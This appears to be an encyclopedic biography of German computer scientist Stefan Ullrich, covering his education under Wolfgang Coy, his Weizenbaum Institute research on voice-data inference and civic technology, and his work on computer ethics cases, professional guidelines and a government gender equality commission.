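# Stefan Ullrich: career and public views of a German computer scientist and ethicist

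## Studies and first posts at Humboldt University, 2000 to 2017

Stefan Ullrich is a computer scientist in Berlin who also studied philosophy. He works on computer ethics and on teaching the public how artificial intelligence (AI) works. He wants people to have what he calls critical AI literacy, which is enough technical and social understanding of AI to judge where people should and should not use it. Until September 2022 he led a research group at the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded institute in Berlin that studies digitalisation. He has since been an associate researcher there but works mainly elsewhere. He studied, earned his doctorate and held his first two research jobs at Humboldt University in Berlin.

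### Weizenbaum, Coy and the criticism of computing

The institute is named after Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), who was born in Berlin to Jewish parents, escaped to the United States in 1936 and became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, one of the first programs that could hold a typed conversation. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for a known pattern, such as "I am" followed by some words, and put those words into a ready-made question, without any representation of what they meant. Many users still felt that it understood them. Weizenbaum later said that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

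That reaction worried Weizenbaum more than the program's engineering had ever interested him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that AI might well be possible but that people should never leave important decisions to computers, because computers lack compassion and wisdom. He also objected to some people's reverence for machines. In an interview with Pörksen, he agreed that "Promethean shame", the philosopher Günther Anders's name for the inferiority people feel before machines they have made, was real and general. The Weizenbaum Institute has since held an anniversary programme titled "60 years of ELIZA, 50 years of computer criticism", which included the lecture *Power, Corruption, and Lies*.

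In Germany, this kind of criticism found a place in computer science departments. Several universities set up chairs of "informatics and society" in the early 1990s, according to an editorial by the FIfF (2012), an association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility. (*Informatik* is the ordinary German word for computer science.) Wolfgang Coy, who later taught Ullrich, helped shape the field.

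In *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Coy*, Coy says he trained in electrical engineering, mathematics and philosophy, and took a doctorate in 1975 on the complexity of hardware tests. He was a professor in Bremen from 1979 and at Humboldt University from 1996. So he came to the social questions from the technical side. He had also written on AI before. His biography in *People* (1998), from the Budapest media centre C3, lists a 1989 book with Lena Bonsiepen that criticised expert systems, which are programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement from stored rules.

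At Humboldt, Coy led a small working group called "Informatics in Education and Society". Humboldt University's *Jahresbericht 1996*, the group's annual report for its first year under him, lists two research staff, one of them Bonsiepen, and one vacancy. In describing their task, its members said that computing had moved out of the laboratory into factories, then offices, then homes, and that the discipline now had to deal with changing economic, legal, social and cultural conditions. The projects in Humboldt University's *Research Areas* include an attempt to widen the debate on intellectual property beyond law and economics, and remote tutorials for a university whose science departments were moving to Adlershof, on the edge of the city.

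In an article in the FIfF's journal, Coy (2018) named two aims for informatics students beyond job skills: reflection on the subject as a whole, and *kritische Urteilskraft*, critical judgement in concrete cases. The word *Urteilskraft* is strongly associated with the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, who comes up repeatedly in Ullrich's work under Coy.

### Two theses and a disputed degree

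Ullrich studied informatics and philosophy at Humboldt University from 2000 to 2009. *Dr. Stefan Ullrich*, his CV on his former research group's site, lists a final thesis in each subject.

The Kant scholar Volker Gerhardt supervised Ullrich's 2008 philosophy thesis, "What is Information?". The question is awkward for a computer scientist. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of 1948, which underlies the engineering, measures information by improbability, so a message of probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. The result of a fair coin toss is therefore one bit, whatever the toss decides. Shannon left meaning out on purpose, which made the theory usable but left philosophers to account for meaning.

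Ullrich wrote his diploma thesis in informatics (2009) on the constructionism of One Laptop per Child, a project started by people from MIT in 2005 to supply schoolchildren in poorer countries with cheap, robust laptops. Constructionism is the learning theory of the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert, who held that children learn best when they make something they can show to others, such as a program that draws a figure, because the result lets them see where their thinking went wrong. On this theory, a laptop is mainly a tool for making things and only secondarily an electronic textbook. Coy supervised the thesis with the media scholar Claus Pias, and it received a 1.0, the best mark on the German scale. Ullrich also chose learning by making as the approach for the AI workshops he planned more than ten years later.

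Accounts differ on what qualification Ullrich earned in philosophy. On his CV he calls himself an "Informatician with a minor degree in Philosophy" and lists his 2008 thesis as a "Graduate Degree (Minor)". The Weizenbaum Institute's *Dr. Stefan Ullrich* page lists a master's degree in philosophy. The Prototype Fund, which supports open-source software projects in Germany, credits him with a "doctorate in computer science and philosophy".

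Translation probably explains some of the discrepancy between "minor" and "master's degree". Before German universities adopted bachelor's and master's degrees in the 2000s, students of technical subjects took a *Diplom* and students of the humanities usually a *Magister*. Both were long first degrees, roughly equivalent to a master's today. A *Diplom* in informatics included a *Nebenfach*, a minor subject from another department, while a *Magister* combined a major with minors, or two majors. "Minor" therefore suggests that philosophy was the second subject of his diploma, but "master's degree" is the usual translation of *Magister*. He lists a separate year, topic and supervisor for philosophy, which suggests more than a few required courses but doesn't establish whether he has a *Magister* or studied philosophy as a minor.

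Ullrich's CV is the most detailed account, and "a minor in philosophy" is the safer description of his philosophy studies. The doctorate in philosophy attributed to him looks like a mistake, since his CV and the institute's page both list only a doctorate in informatics. In *Dr. Stefan Ulrich* (the page misspells his surname), a profile he wrote for the German Informatics Society's 2021 conference, he also says he has a doctorate in computer science and calls himself a philosopher without mentioning a philosophy degree.

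### Research posts, 2009 to 2015

After Ullrich received his diploma, Coy hired him as academic staff in the working group, where he stayed until 2013. German universities commonly employ doctoral candidates in this way. In 2011 he also became spokesperson of the Informatics and Ethics group of the German Informatics Society (GI), the country's professional association of computer scientists.

The best inside view of the group is *Per Anhalter durch die Turing-Galaxis* ("The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Turing Galaxy"), a book that six of the group's younger members made for Coy in the year he turned 65. It appeared in November 2012. Ullrich edited it with Andrea Knaut, Christian Kühne, Constanze Kurz, Jörg Pohle and Rainer Rehak, and did the layout with Elisabeth Lindinger. "Turing Galaxy" is Coy's term for a culture in which the computer has become the leading medium, modeled on Marshall McLuhan's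 "Gutenberg Galaxy" for print culture.

It is a *Festschrift*, a volume in honour of a scholar. In the preface, one of the editors proposes not mentioning this, since they had all agreed on no cult of personality. The preface is a short play in which six exhausted people in a breakfast café fail to write a preface, then notice that the walls are soft and white and that the door has no handle on the inside. In the mirror they can make out a few reversed letters of a sign, which spell part of "Informatik und Gesellschaft". The contributions are warmer than the preface. In *Zeit und Verstehen*, Booss-Bavnbek (2012) remembers decades of conversation with Coy during stopovers of one or two hours at Bremen station. Coy seemed convinced at first that this was enough time for anything important, and less sure of it as he grew older. Another chapter takes its title from an adapted line of Kant's on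 the freedom to use one's understanding without another's guidance.

From 2013 to 2015 Ullrich worked at Humboldt University in the cluster of excellence *Bild Wissen Gestaltung* (roughly "Image, Knowledge, Design"). Clusters of excellence are large research associations that the German federal and state governments fund through a national competition. Coy and the cultural historian Wolfgang Schäffner headed his project, "Shaping Knowledge". According to Humboldt University's *Stefan Ullrich*, the project's members asked how people use complex artefacts, partly physical and partly digital, to produce, organise and preserve knowledge. They also asked how a physical carrier of information relates to its digital counterpart, and what it takes to understand a digital object properly.

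The second of these is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. A reader can open a three-hundred-year-old book and start reading, but nobody can read a file without a program for its format and a machine to run the program, so whoever wants to keep the knowledge in it has to keep those as well. Ullrich summed up his work in the cluster as research on the tension between *techne* and *episteme*, the Greek words for knowing how to make something and knowing that something is so.

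Ullrich's five-page article *Informationelle Mü(n)digkeit* appeared in 2014 in *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit*, a journal on data protection and data security. The title is an untranslatable pun. *Mündigkeit* is maturity, the condition of an adult who can speak and decide for himself. Without the bracketed *n*, it becomes *Müdigkeit*, tiredness. "Informational" recalls informational self-determination, the right to decide what happens to one's personal data, which Germany's Constitutional Court derived from the constitution in 1983. Together, the words suggest a citizen who has the right to decide about his data and is worn out by having to. *Mündigkeit* is also the central word of the essay from which Ullrich took the subject of his dissertation.

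### The dissertation on the public use of reason

Ullrich received his doctorate in informatics for *Informationstechnische Grundlagen, Werkzeuge und Praktiken des öffentlichen Vernunftgebrauchs* (2017). His own English title, "Information Technology Fundamentals, Tools and Practices of Public Reasoning", loses the German title's allusion to Kant's "public use of reason" (*öffentlicher Vernunftgebrauch*).

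Kant introduced the term in his 1784 essay on what enlightenment is. He defined enlightenment as people's way out of an immaturity (*Unmündigkeit*) that is their own fault, and immaturity as the inability to use one's understanding without someone else's direction. A single person finds it hard to get out, he argued, because immaturity is comfortable and most people have grown fond of it. A public has a better chance if it is free to use reason publicly.

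Kant's definition runs counter to today's usage. A person makes *public* use of reason when writing as a scholar for the whole reading public, and *private* use when exercising an office, even a state office. Authorities may tightly restrict the private use, but the public use must always be free. An army officer on duty must carry out an order without arguing about whether it makes sense, but may publish an essay on the faults of the military service and leave the public to judge it. Likewise, a taxpayer must pay but may write against the tax, and a clergyman must teach his church's creed but may criticise it in print.

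A reading public needs printers, booksellers, journals and a postal service. Kant, whose essay came out in a Berlin monthly, could take these for granted. Ullrich, writing as a computer scientist when computers and networks had taken over much of the work of the press, made the technical side his subject and asked about its foundations, tools and practices. His three supervisors were Coy, the sociologist Volker Grassmuck, and Hans-Jörg Kreowski, a theoretical computer scientist in Bremen; none was a philosopher. He received the grade *magna cum laude*, the second highest.

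The supervisors all came from one circle. Grassmuck had published a book on free software as common property and had edited a 2009 report with Coy on copyright and creative work in the digital world. Kreowski had been Coy's colleague in Bremen and congratulated him on his 65th birthday in the FIfF's journal. Coy had by then been Ullrich's diploma supervisor, his employer and one of the heads of his cluster project. Professors in Germany often supervise the people they employ, but these ties meant that Ullrich's view of computing formed almost entirely in one school.

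Ullrich dates his doctorate to 2016–2017 on his CV, but he must have started it earlier, because Humboldt University already described him as Coy's doctoral candidate in its profile from his time in the cluster. He lists no university post between the end of his cluster job in 2015 and his start at the Weizenbaum Institute in 2018.

He returned to the theme in a later project at the institute, "Informational Sustainability and the Public Sphere" (2022–2023). The project description on the Weizenbaum Institute page begins with the claim that public reasoning needs publics. People in the salons and coffee houses of the Enlightenment talked face to face, but their knowledge and topics came from the leading printed media of the day. The next question in the description is whether mass media still exist, or only "hyper-individual media", produced by economic pressure and psychological tricks for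 holding attention.

On Kant's terms this would be a serious loss. His officer addresses the whole reading public, and if every reader gets a different selection, the officer's essay may reach only people who already agree with it. The public use of reason would then fail even though nobody had censored anything. But Kant's public was small and educated, and the officer had to find a printer. The networks that split the audience have also let in many people who could never have published before. Ullrich leaves it as a question whether a common public still exists, which seems right, because answering it would require studying what people actually read.

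Ullrich has continued to work on public reasoning. The Ecologic Institute, which hosted his talk on AI in Berlin in 2026, named it in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as a focus of his work, along with knowledge and decision-making. He asked the audience whether the convenience of intelligent systems might lead people to give up their own judgement. Kant made a similar complaint in 1784 about readers who were glad to have a book that did their understanding for them.

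## Research posts at the Weizenbaum Institute and elsewhere since 2018

Ullrich joined the Weizenbaum Institute as a postdoctoral researcher in 2018 and led a research group there called "Responsibility and the Internet of Things". The Federal Ministry of Education and Research had chosen a consortium from Berlin and Brandenburg in 2017 to set up the institute, also known as the German Internet Institute, as a national centre for research on the internet and society. Five universities run it: the Free University, Humboldt University, the Technical University (TU) and the University of the Arts, all in Berlin, and the University of Potsdam. Their partners are the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems, which does applied computer science, and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center.

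The ministry, which funds the institute, provided 50 million euros for a set-up phase from September 2017 to September 2022. In 2022 the federal government added 36 million for the period until 2025. Ullrich's research group was one of 21 at the institute during the set-up phase.

### The research group

The Internet of Things consists of everyday objects with sensors and a network connection, such as smart speakers, heating controls and cars. Responsibility is hard to assign in such a system. A smart speaker involves the firm that built it, the firm that runs the servers, the developers who write extra functions for it and the owner. A visitor whose voice it records has not consented, and if someone misuses the recording, each party involved can blame another.

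Ullrich's CV describes his subject at the institute as the impact of ubiquitous information technology on society. That subject is broad, and the group's work ranged from voice assistants to volunteers who collect environmental data. The group used its initials, RIoT, for its website.

Two professors were responsible for the group's work as its principal investigators. Ina Schieferdecker, a software engineer, was one of the institute's founding directors, and Bettina Berendt is a computer scientist who works on data mining and privacy. The younger researchers included Jacob Leon Kröger, who studied what sensor data reveal about people, and Andrea Hamm, who studied civic technology, meaning digital tools that citizens build or run for public purposes. Kröger and Hamm were first authors on the three studies that follow, and Ullrich was a co-author on each.

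### What a voice gives away

*Personal information inference from voice recordings* (Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues, 2022) examines what a recording reveals through the way a person talks, a less obvious concern than a device overhearing a credit card number or a political opinion. Hesitations and slips can point to drunkenness, hoarseness and coughs to an infection, and pitch and loudness to a mood. In research competitions, programs have detected intoxication from speech with up to 91% accuracy, and one system estimated speakers' ages with an average error of 4.7 years.

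Those results come from particular experimental set-ups, and a noisy room or a cheap microphone can spoil them. Kröger and colleagues suspect that large companies, which have more data and money, can do better than the published research. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because companies often keep their methods secret.

The researchers surveyed people in the United Kingdom online in June 2020. Of the 1,277 who signed up, 235 quit before the end and 353 failed an attention check. The researchers removed six more for obviously poor answers, which left 683, aged 18 to 69, who matched the population by age and gender. Participants watched a video of less than two minutes about what companies could infer from a voice, and had to enter a code from its last frames to prove they had watched it through. Then they said how aware they had been of eight kinds of inference.

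Across the eight, an average of 67.6% had been "not at all" or only "slightly" aware. Awareness was lowest for health, where only 18.7% had been at least somewhat aware that a recording can reveal physical and mental illness. Asked how often they had consciously thought about such inferences before, 42.5% answered never and 28.4% rarely.

Expertise helped less than one might expect. About half (49.4%) of the 120 participants with much professional experience in computer science were in the two lowest categories of awareness, as were 43.1% of the 60 with much experience in data mining, which involves extracting this kind of information. Age, gender, experience and attitudes to privacy together explained only 15 to 20% of the variation in awareness, so the researchers had little reason to single out any one group as vulnerable, such as older or less educated people.

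Surprisingly, fewer than half of the participants (48.2%) said they had been at least somewhat aware that a recording can reveal a speaker's gender and age, an inference anyone who has answered a call from a stranger has made. Participants probably took the question to be about software and companies, in which case the low numbers partly reflect how seldom people think of a voice as data. True awareness may have been even lower, though, because participants answered after the video, when it is easy to believe one knew it all along.

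After the video, about 41% of people were "quite" or "very" worried, and about 39% were "slightly" worried or not at all. In the free-text answers, twelve people mentioned Big Brother, while another wrote that with a technology they like, "I don't care about side effects". Kröger and colleagues attributed most of the unconcerned answers to people's limited knowledge of how others could misuse the data. That must be right for some answers, but a person can also understand the risk and mind it less than a privacy researcher would. A line or two of free text is weak evidence of which explanation applies.

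The researchers also tested whether the video changed people's plans to use voice assistants such as Alexa or Siri. They asked 349 participants about their plans both before and after the video. Because people tend to repeat an answer they have just given, they asked the other 334 only afterwards, to check whether asking twice had distorted the result. Interest in using the assistants fell significantly. The study doesn't show whether the drop lasted, since participants stated their intentions within minutes of the video's warning and nobody followed up on what they did.

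Data protection law relies heavily on informed consent, but Kröger and colleagues concluded that consent is hardly informed if even data miners don't know what they are giving away. The researchers want the law to treat inferences about a person as personal data, with the same protection as data the person handed over.

The argument is close to that of Ullrich's 2014 article about citizens worn out by their own right to decide. But the line of research was Kröger's, whose earlier literature review supplied the list of inferences. Ullrich was the last of five authors. Many fields customarily list the head of the group last, so his position is weak evidence of how much of the work he did.

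### Games and civic technology

*Surveilling the gamers* (Kröger, Raschke and colleagues, 2023), published in *Entertainment Computing* with Ullrich as the last of four authors, extended the argument to video games. The researchers sorted the kinds of data that games collect and gathered published evidence on what someone could infer from them. They had no participants and took no measurements of their own. Games can collect much more than scores. Microsoft's privacy statement, for instance, covers users' voice clips, which may include background sounds. A game can also log how a player behaves over hundreds of hours, including how fast they react and how much they spend.

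Hackread's trade-press summary, *How data collected in gaming can be used to breach user privacy*, is mostly about attackers who obtain such data. Game companies can draw the same inferences from data they hold lawfully, which is a harder problem because better security doesn't prevent it. As a review, the paper can show that this is possible but not how many companies do it. Legal scholars in Australia have since listed the paper among the seminal works on the subject.

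The third study is about people who collect environmental data themselves. In many such projects, volunteers start well, building cheap sensors and publishing the readings, but soon stop. Hamm wanted to know why some projects last. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *New Publication* (2021), she was the first author, followed by Yuya Shibuya of the University of Tokyo, Ullrich, and Tessy Cerratto Pargman of Stockholm University. The four presented the study in May 2021 at CHI, the main international conference on how people use computers.

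The researchers picked two long-lasting initiatives that had spread across the world. For each, they mapped who was in contact with whom on Twitter, analysed the content of the posts and interviewed experts. They concluded that a combination of three things had kept the initiatives going and growing: citizens collected and owned the data, the technology was open and easy to obtain, and each initiative had a public story that gave it a voice on its environmental issue.

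All of this is believable, but both initiatives survived, so the study is better read as a close description of two successes than as a guide for others. If most failed initiatives also had open technology and a good story, these factors don't explain survival, and only a comparison with failures could show that. Twitter data also favour the public story as an explanation, because initiatives use Twitter to tell it.

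CSAuthors, a database of computer science publications, lists at least 15 works by Ullrich between 2014 and 2025. Of those from his years as group leader and just after, only the three studies are full research papers, and someone else was the first author of each. Most of the other entries are short pieces in German for fellow computer scientists.

### His own writing on responsibility and the public

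Ullrich wrote alone on broader subjects. Springer published his book *Boulevard Digital* in January 2020. Its third chapter, *Öffentlichkeit* (Ullrich, 2020), discusses the public sphere, the setting of his dissertation. In German, *Boulevard* is a street for strolling and also the usual word for the tabloid press, which vendors used to sell on the street. The title therefore allows for two pictures of the internet, as a place where strangers meet and as a market for sensation.

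The year before, in *Diktatorin Verantwortung*, a three-page workshop contribution to the German Informatics Society's annual conference, Ullrich (2019) cast responsibility as a dictator, using the feminine form because the German noun is feminine. The title is provocative because computer scientists who write about ethics usually ask for more responsibility, and Ullrich headed a group with the word in its name. His book chapter from 2017, just before he joined the institute, is titled "Ausrechnen statt entscheiden" ("calculating instead of deciding"), which is close to *From Judgment to Calculation*, the subtitle of Joseph Weizenbaum's best-known book.

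His most ambitious idea from this period is "informational sustainability", which he proposed in the 2022–2023 project on the public sphere. Sustainability usually has ecological, economic and social dimensions. According to his institute profile, the concept is a study of the informational conditions on which all three depend, not simply a fourth dimension. For example, a town that wants clean groundwater in fifty years needs people to test the water, store the results in a form that others can still read, and show them to residents. If any of these steps fails, the town may keep polluting the water without knowing it.

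The project description applies the same thought to the press. It raises the questions of whether the "Fourth Estate", which acts as a check on power, can sustain itself and what a fifth or sixth estate might be. This extends the worry about hyper-individual media: a society that can't maintain a common source of information will find it hard to agree on any other long-term goal.

Ullrich modelled informational sustainability on informational self-determination, but the two principles can conflict. Self-determination protects individuals against people who want their data, and in practice it often means that less data changes hands. Informational sustainability seems to require that more data circulate, and for longer. For example, a dense network of sensors that measures a building's energy use to help protect the climate also shows when the tenants are at home. Ullrich's concept needs more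 work because it doesn't yet establish which principle should give way.

He planned a joint journal article and a contribution to a conference in Münster in June 2023. The conference belonged to Bits & Bäume ("Bits & Trees"), which brings together people from the digital and environmental movements. Ullrich sits on the board of Bits & Bäume, according to the Prototype Fund. CSAuthors lists no article under the concept's name, but it covers only computer science, so a journal in another field might have published one.

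### Posts after the group

Ullrich led the group until 14 September 2022, the month in which the institute's set-up phase ended. The timing suggests that his post ended with the phase and not because of anything particular to him. By then he had already been an associate researcher in another of the institute's groups, "Digitalisation, Sustainability and Participation", since 1 January. The overlap of more than eight months looks strange but needn't be a mistake, since a person can lead one group and belong to a second. (The head of the second group is André Ullrich, a different person.)

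His main work moved to the AI Ideas Workshop for Environmental Protection, an initiative of the federal environment ministry. He is employed by ZUG, the non-profit company that runs the workshop and manages programmes for the ministry. The initiative's English names include Civic Tech Lab and Eco AI Lab. The second name appears in Civic Coding's *ECO AI LAB*, an undated contact page with an address in Berlin.

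Descriptions of his job there differ mainly in wording. He is listed in his institute profile as coordinator for digital education, while the Prototype Fund calls him a consultant in charge of science communication and the teaching of AI systems. "Consultant" is probably a translation of his German title, *Referent*, which in and around German ministries means a staff member responsible for a particular subject, not an outside adviser. He had moved from research to education but still did some work at the institute, where one of his projects in 2022 and 2023 was to develop a practical AI workshop with his new employer.

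In 2023 Ullrich suspended his work for the AI Ideas Workshop while he filled in as professor of media aesthetics and media technology at Leuphana University in Lüneburg, south-east of Hamburg. German universities often fill a vacant chair with a substitute, who does a professor's work for a limited period, usually without any claim to the chair. The subject was unusual for someone with a doctorate in informatics, but less so for a student of Coy, who thought of the computer as a medium. Claus Pias, who had helped supervise Ullrich's diploma thesis, was already a professor at Leuphana.

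He had returned by 2025, when the Creative Bureaucracy Festival, a Berlin event about innovation in public administration, introduced him as responsible for digital education and science communication at the AI Ideas Workshop. His institute profile still lists him at Leuphana, but it also describes the June 2023 conference as a future event, so the festival's account is more current.

CSAuthors also lists TU Berlin among his affiliations, without a date, but this probably wasn't a separate job. TU Berlin is one of the universities that run the Weizenbaum Institute, and on the voice study, Ullrich and two of his co-authors gave the two together as their affiliation. A database that splits such a joint affiliation would list one post as two.

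His current post, at the end of 2026, is less certain. He still speaks publicly about AI, as in his talk at the Ecologic Institute this year, but the latest dated statement of his post is the festival's, from 2025. The last dated trace of the AI Ideas Workshop is from November 2025, when Umwelt im Unterricht (2025), the environment ministry's service for teachers, published a worksheet linking to a comic about sustainable AI on the workshop's website. The link shows that the ministry still thought the site worth sending pupils to, but not that the workshop still had staff then or has had any since.

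## Ethics work in the German Informatics Society and on public commissions

Ullrich has volunteered for many years in the German Informatics Society (GI), which has represented computer scientists in research, business and public administration since 1969. According to Michael in *German Informatics Society (GI)*, the society has 14 sections, more than 30 active regional groups and many specialist groups, including the Informatics and Ethics group.

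In the early 1980s, when West Germans were arguing about new nuclear missiles, the presidium of the German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik, GI) declared that ethical questions of computing were not the society's business. The FIfF was founded in 1984 in response, as Coy (2018) recalled in *Kein Problem! Alles klar, oder …?*, his acceptance speech for the FIfF's Weizenbaum medal. The GI set up a group on "informatics and responsibility" in 1987 and adopted its first ethical guidelines in 1994. The Informatics and Ethics group formed while members were revising those guidelines. In a GI brochure, the group calls itself a *Stachel*, a thorn or goad that starts controversies, and says it is not a supreme ethical authority.

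Ullrich's CV lists him as the group's spokesperson from 2011 to 2019. The GI's 2021 conference site lists him as deputy. His Weizenbaum Institute profile describes him as deputy in the main text, but as "Spokesperson" since January 2011 in a list further down. The list is probably out of date, since it gives the same starting year as the CV. In February 2023, Carsten Trinitis, who was filling a chair in computer architecture at the Technical University of Munich, was spokesperson and Ullrich was his deputy. No later dated record of either post has turned up, so others may hold them by now.

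### A doctor, a fax machine and eight questions

The group's members write Gewissensbits, a series of short invented cases. The name is a pun on *Gewissensbisse*, pangs (literally "bites") of conscience. A case is usually two or three pages long. It introduces a few people, one of whom faces a decision, and ends before that person decides. A list of questions follows, without answers.

Debora Weber-Wulff, a professor of media informatics in Berlin, and Ullrich published the case "Analog-/Digital-Graben" ("The Analogue/Digital Divide") in 2020. Class, Coy and colleagues reprinted it in *Gewissensbisse* (2023), the group's collection of 50 cases. The case is about Matthias, a doctor in a public health office during the Covid-19 pandemic, and his partner Melanie, a software engineer. Matthias complains to her that people wait days or weeks for test results, although the laboratories need only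 hours. When she asks why, he explains, even though his superior has told the staff that whatever happens in the office stays in the office.

The staff fill in forms by hand, in blue ink, so they can tell an original from a black-and-white copy. The laboratory types the details into its own system and faxes back the result, because nobody is supposed to send personal data over the internet. An old computer at the office saves several thousand faxes a day, each under the name "Telefax" and a number. Someone then has to open each file, read the reference number and the result, rename the file and move it to the right folder. When that person makes a mistake, the office has to ask the laboratory again.

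Melanie suggests a modern fax machine and software that reads and files the faxes. She says that a machine, unlike a human, makes no mistakes. Matthias replies that the office forbids equipment that staff have bought themselves, and that approval takes at least six months and includes checks on data protection and medical safety. She offers to buy the machine with him and set it up over the weekend for free. The story ends with Matthias tempted but unsure.

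By then Matthias has already made one decision, almost without noticing, by telling Melanie how the office works. Weber-Wulff and Ullrich's eight questions cover both that decision and the one still to come. They ask whether general procedures need to be secret at all, whether an emergency can justify breaking the secrecy, and whether a reading error by the software would differ morally from a clerk's slip. In the last question, they change the facts so that laboratories in most towns report only positive results. There would then be fewer faxes and less need for Melanie's machine, but a lost fax would do more harm because the office would assume the test was negative.

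It's a good case because the rules blocking Matthias are slow for a reason. A private machine full of health records, unknown to the office's own IT staff, is a serious security risk. Nobody in the story explains this, so a reader who initially sides with Melanie has to work it out or hear it from someone else in the group. However, the case includes no guidance on how to weigh faster results for thousands of people against a risk to their data. Readers may also overlook options the characters never mention, such as asking the head of the office for an emergency purchase.

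According to Coy, group discussions tend to begin with everyone saying the case is clear, until one person explains it and another objects that it isn't like that at all. He once spent three quarters of an hour on a "clear" case with the president of the GI before they established what it was about.

Class and colleagues leave out model answers on principle. They argue that people produce ethical insight by discussing a case, whereas an equation's solution exists before anyone looks for it. They disagree with the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who hoped that two people in a dispute could say "Calculemus" ("let us calculate") and see who was right. Ullrich had already given a talk called "Calculemus" in 2018, a year after his chapter on calculating instead of deciding. The editors don't treat all answers as equally good, since they take human dignity as fixed. That excludes the worst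 answers but does little to resolve the health office case, where both privacy and a quick test result matter to the same patients.

### From a journal column to a book

Weber-Wulff led the group's turn to case discussions in 2009, when she published a first book, *Gewissensbisse*, with Christina Class, Coy, Constanze Kurz and David Zellhöfer. The cases were already a regular column in *Informatik Spektrum*, a GI journal, when Ullrich became spokesperson.

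He is a named author of at least six of the column's cases, each written with one colleague. They include the fax case, one about blockchains with Coy, and cases with Class (Class and Ullrich, 2019), Weber-Wulff (Ullrich and Weber-Wulff, 2019), Gudrun Schiedermeier (Schiedermeier and Ullrich, 2020) and Rainer Rehak (Ullrich and Rehak, 2021).

The series gradually moved from print to the web. In 2018 Coy was already recommending the many cases on the Gewissensbits website, and said they clearly warranted a second book. The column still appeared in *Informatik Spektrum* in the fourth issue of 2022, with a case by Schiedermeier, Trinitis and Gräfe (2022). Since 2023 it has appeared in the GI's members' magazine, *.inf*, and the group still publishes new cases online.

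The second book came out in 2023. Its editors are Class, Coy, Kurz, Otto Obert, Rehak, Trinitis, Ullrich and Weber-Wulff. The Weizenbaum Institute paid for open access, so anyone may download, copy and adapt the cases.

The editors recommend at least ninety minutes for a school session. The teacher introduces ethics in computing for no more than fifteen minutes, then hands out printed cases, with or without the questions, to groups of three to five. Pupils read alone for fifteen to twenty minutes, then argue for about half an hour while making a poster. They have to settle on a possible solution to make the poster, which they then present in five minutes. At a university, the lecturer can instead assign each group one character and have the group argue only from that person's position.

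The editors report that almost everyone starts out believing the case has a simple solution, but that members of the same group often have quite different solutions in mind. They also report up to 350 applicants for the twelve places in a seminar of this kind in Munich, which is good evidence of demand. Nobody in the group seems to have studied whether former students later act differently at work.

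### The ethical guidelines of 2018

The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI) revised its ethical guidelines in 2004 and again in 2018. The current version, *Unsere Ethischen Leitlinien*, has a preamble and twelve articles. Under the guidelines, members should keep their knowledge up to date, know the law and try to understand the people their systems affect. They should also work to give those people a say in the design, especially when a system can influence, control or monitor them. Teachers of informatics should encourage critical thinking, and their students should demand it.

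Article 9, on civil courage, is the most far-reaching. It calls on members to stand up for human dignity even when laws or contracts don't require it or conflict with it. In justified exceptional cases, this can include telling the public about abuses. Matthias might read the article as permission to speak about the fax machine, but probably not to install a new one.

At least one change since 2004 dates from 2008 or later. In the preamble, members undertake to promote the right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems, which Germany's Constitutional Court first recognised in 2008 in a case about secret online searches of computers.

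Before the 2018 vote, the drafters worked through about 150 contributions to a discussion held partly online. The presidium, which adopts guidelines under the society's statutes (Gesellschaft für Informatik, *Management*), then spent a whole evening on the text. By Coy's account, Ullrich and the society's president guided the session, and the presidium agreed on the text after a few small changes. Ullrich also presented the guidelines abroad on a conference poster, *The german informatics society's new ethical guidelines* (Trinitis, Class and Ullrich, 2019). It is unclear which sentences of the guidelines, if any, he wrote.

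The GI can't enforce its guidelines. The preamble says members "commit themselves" to them, but under Article 12 the society only encourages members to follow the text and tries to mediate in conflicts. Coy compared this with the British Computer Society, which can expel members and, at least in the past, could shut them out of certain jobs by doing so. Members of the Association for Computing Machinery, the large American society, accept its code when they join. A German programmer who exposes an abuse under Article 9 can expect the GI to offer mediation but little else. Germany had no general law to protect whistleblowers until 2023.

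Critics see the lack of binding force as the main weakness of such codes. Thiel (2020) objected in *Viel Lärm um Wenig* ("Much Ado About Little"), published in the FIfF's journal, that ethical guidelines for developing algorithms often bind nobody. Coy answers that the GI never meant its guidelines as Ten Commandments and wants people to practise arguing about conflicts. The preamble supports him, since its stated aim is to make moral conflicts a subject of joint thought and action.

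The answer is fair, but it means judging the guidelines by their effect on teaching, where the results are mixed. Five years after the new guidelines, Class and colleagues still regretted that informatics degrees didn't always include a compulsory ethics course. They suggested fitting a case into a software engineering course instead.

### The Third Gender Equality Report

Ullrich was a member of the independent commission for the German government's third report on equality between women and men. Franziska Giffey, the minister responsible, appointed the commission's eleven members on 5 April 2019, with the economist Aysel Yollu-Tok as chair. Ullrich and Claude Draude, a professor in Kassel, were the computer scientists among them. The government has to report to parliament on equality once in every legislative term. For each report, a commission writes an expert opinion and the government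 adds its response.

Giffey asked what was needed to shape the digital economy so that women and men have equal *Verwirklichungschancen*, real opportunities to live as they choose. The Sachverständigenkommission für den Dritten Gleichstellungsbericht ordered 17 studies, held five hearings and submitted its opinion, *Digitalisierung geschlechtergerecht gestalten* ("Shaping Digitalisation in a Gender-Equitable Way"), on 26 January 2021. The opinion is almost 200 pages long and contains 101 recommendations.

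The members pictured their subject as an onion, with the digital industry, which makes the technology, at the core. The next layer is businesses that couldn't exist without that technology, such as online platforms, followed by the rest of the economy as it adopts digital tools, and finally society as a whole. For each layer, they examined who has access to technology, who can really use it and who designs it.

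Their central claim is that technology isn't neutral, because people build it for one setting and it then operates in another. In the short version, the Sachverständigenkommission gives the example of a robot mower whose sensors can't tell a heap of leaves from a curled-up hedgehog. Another example is from autumn 2020, when Özlem Türeci and Uğur Şahin of BioNTech had developed a Covid-19 vaccine. Germany's largest search engine correctly presented Şahin as the company's chief executive but Türeci only as his wife, although she ran BioNTech's clinical development. This need not have been intentional, because the press had concentrated on Şahin and an algorithm that learns from what people write and click can easily repeat the pattern.

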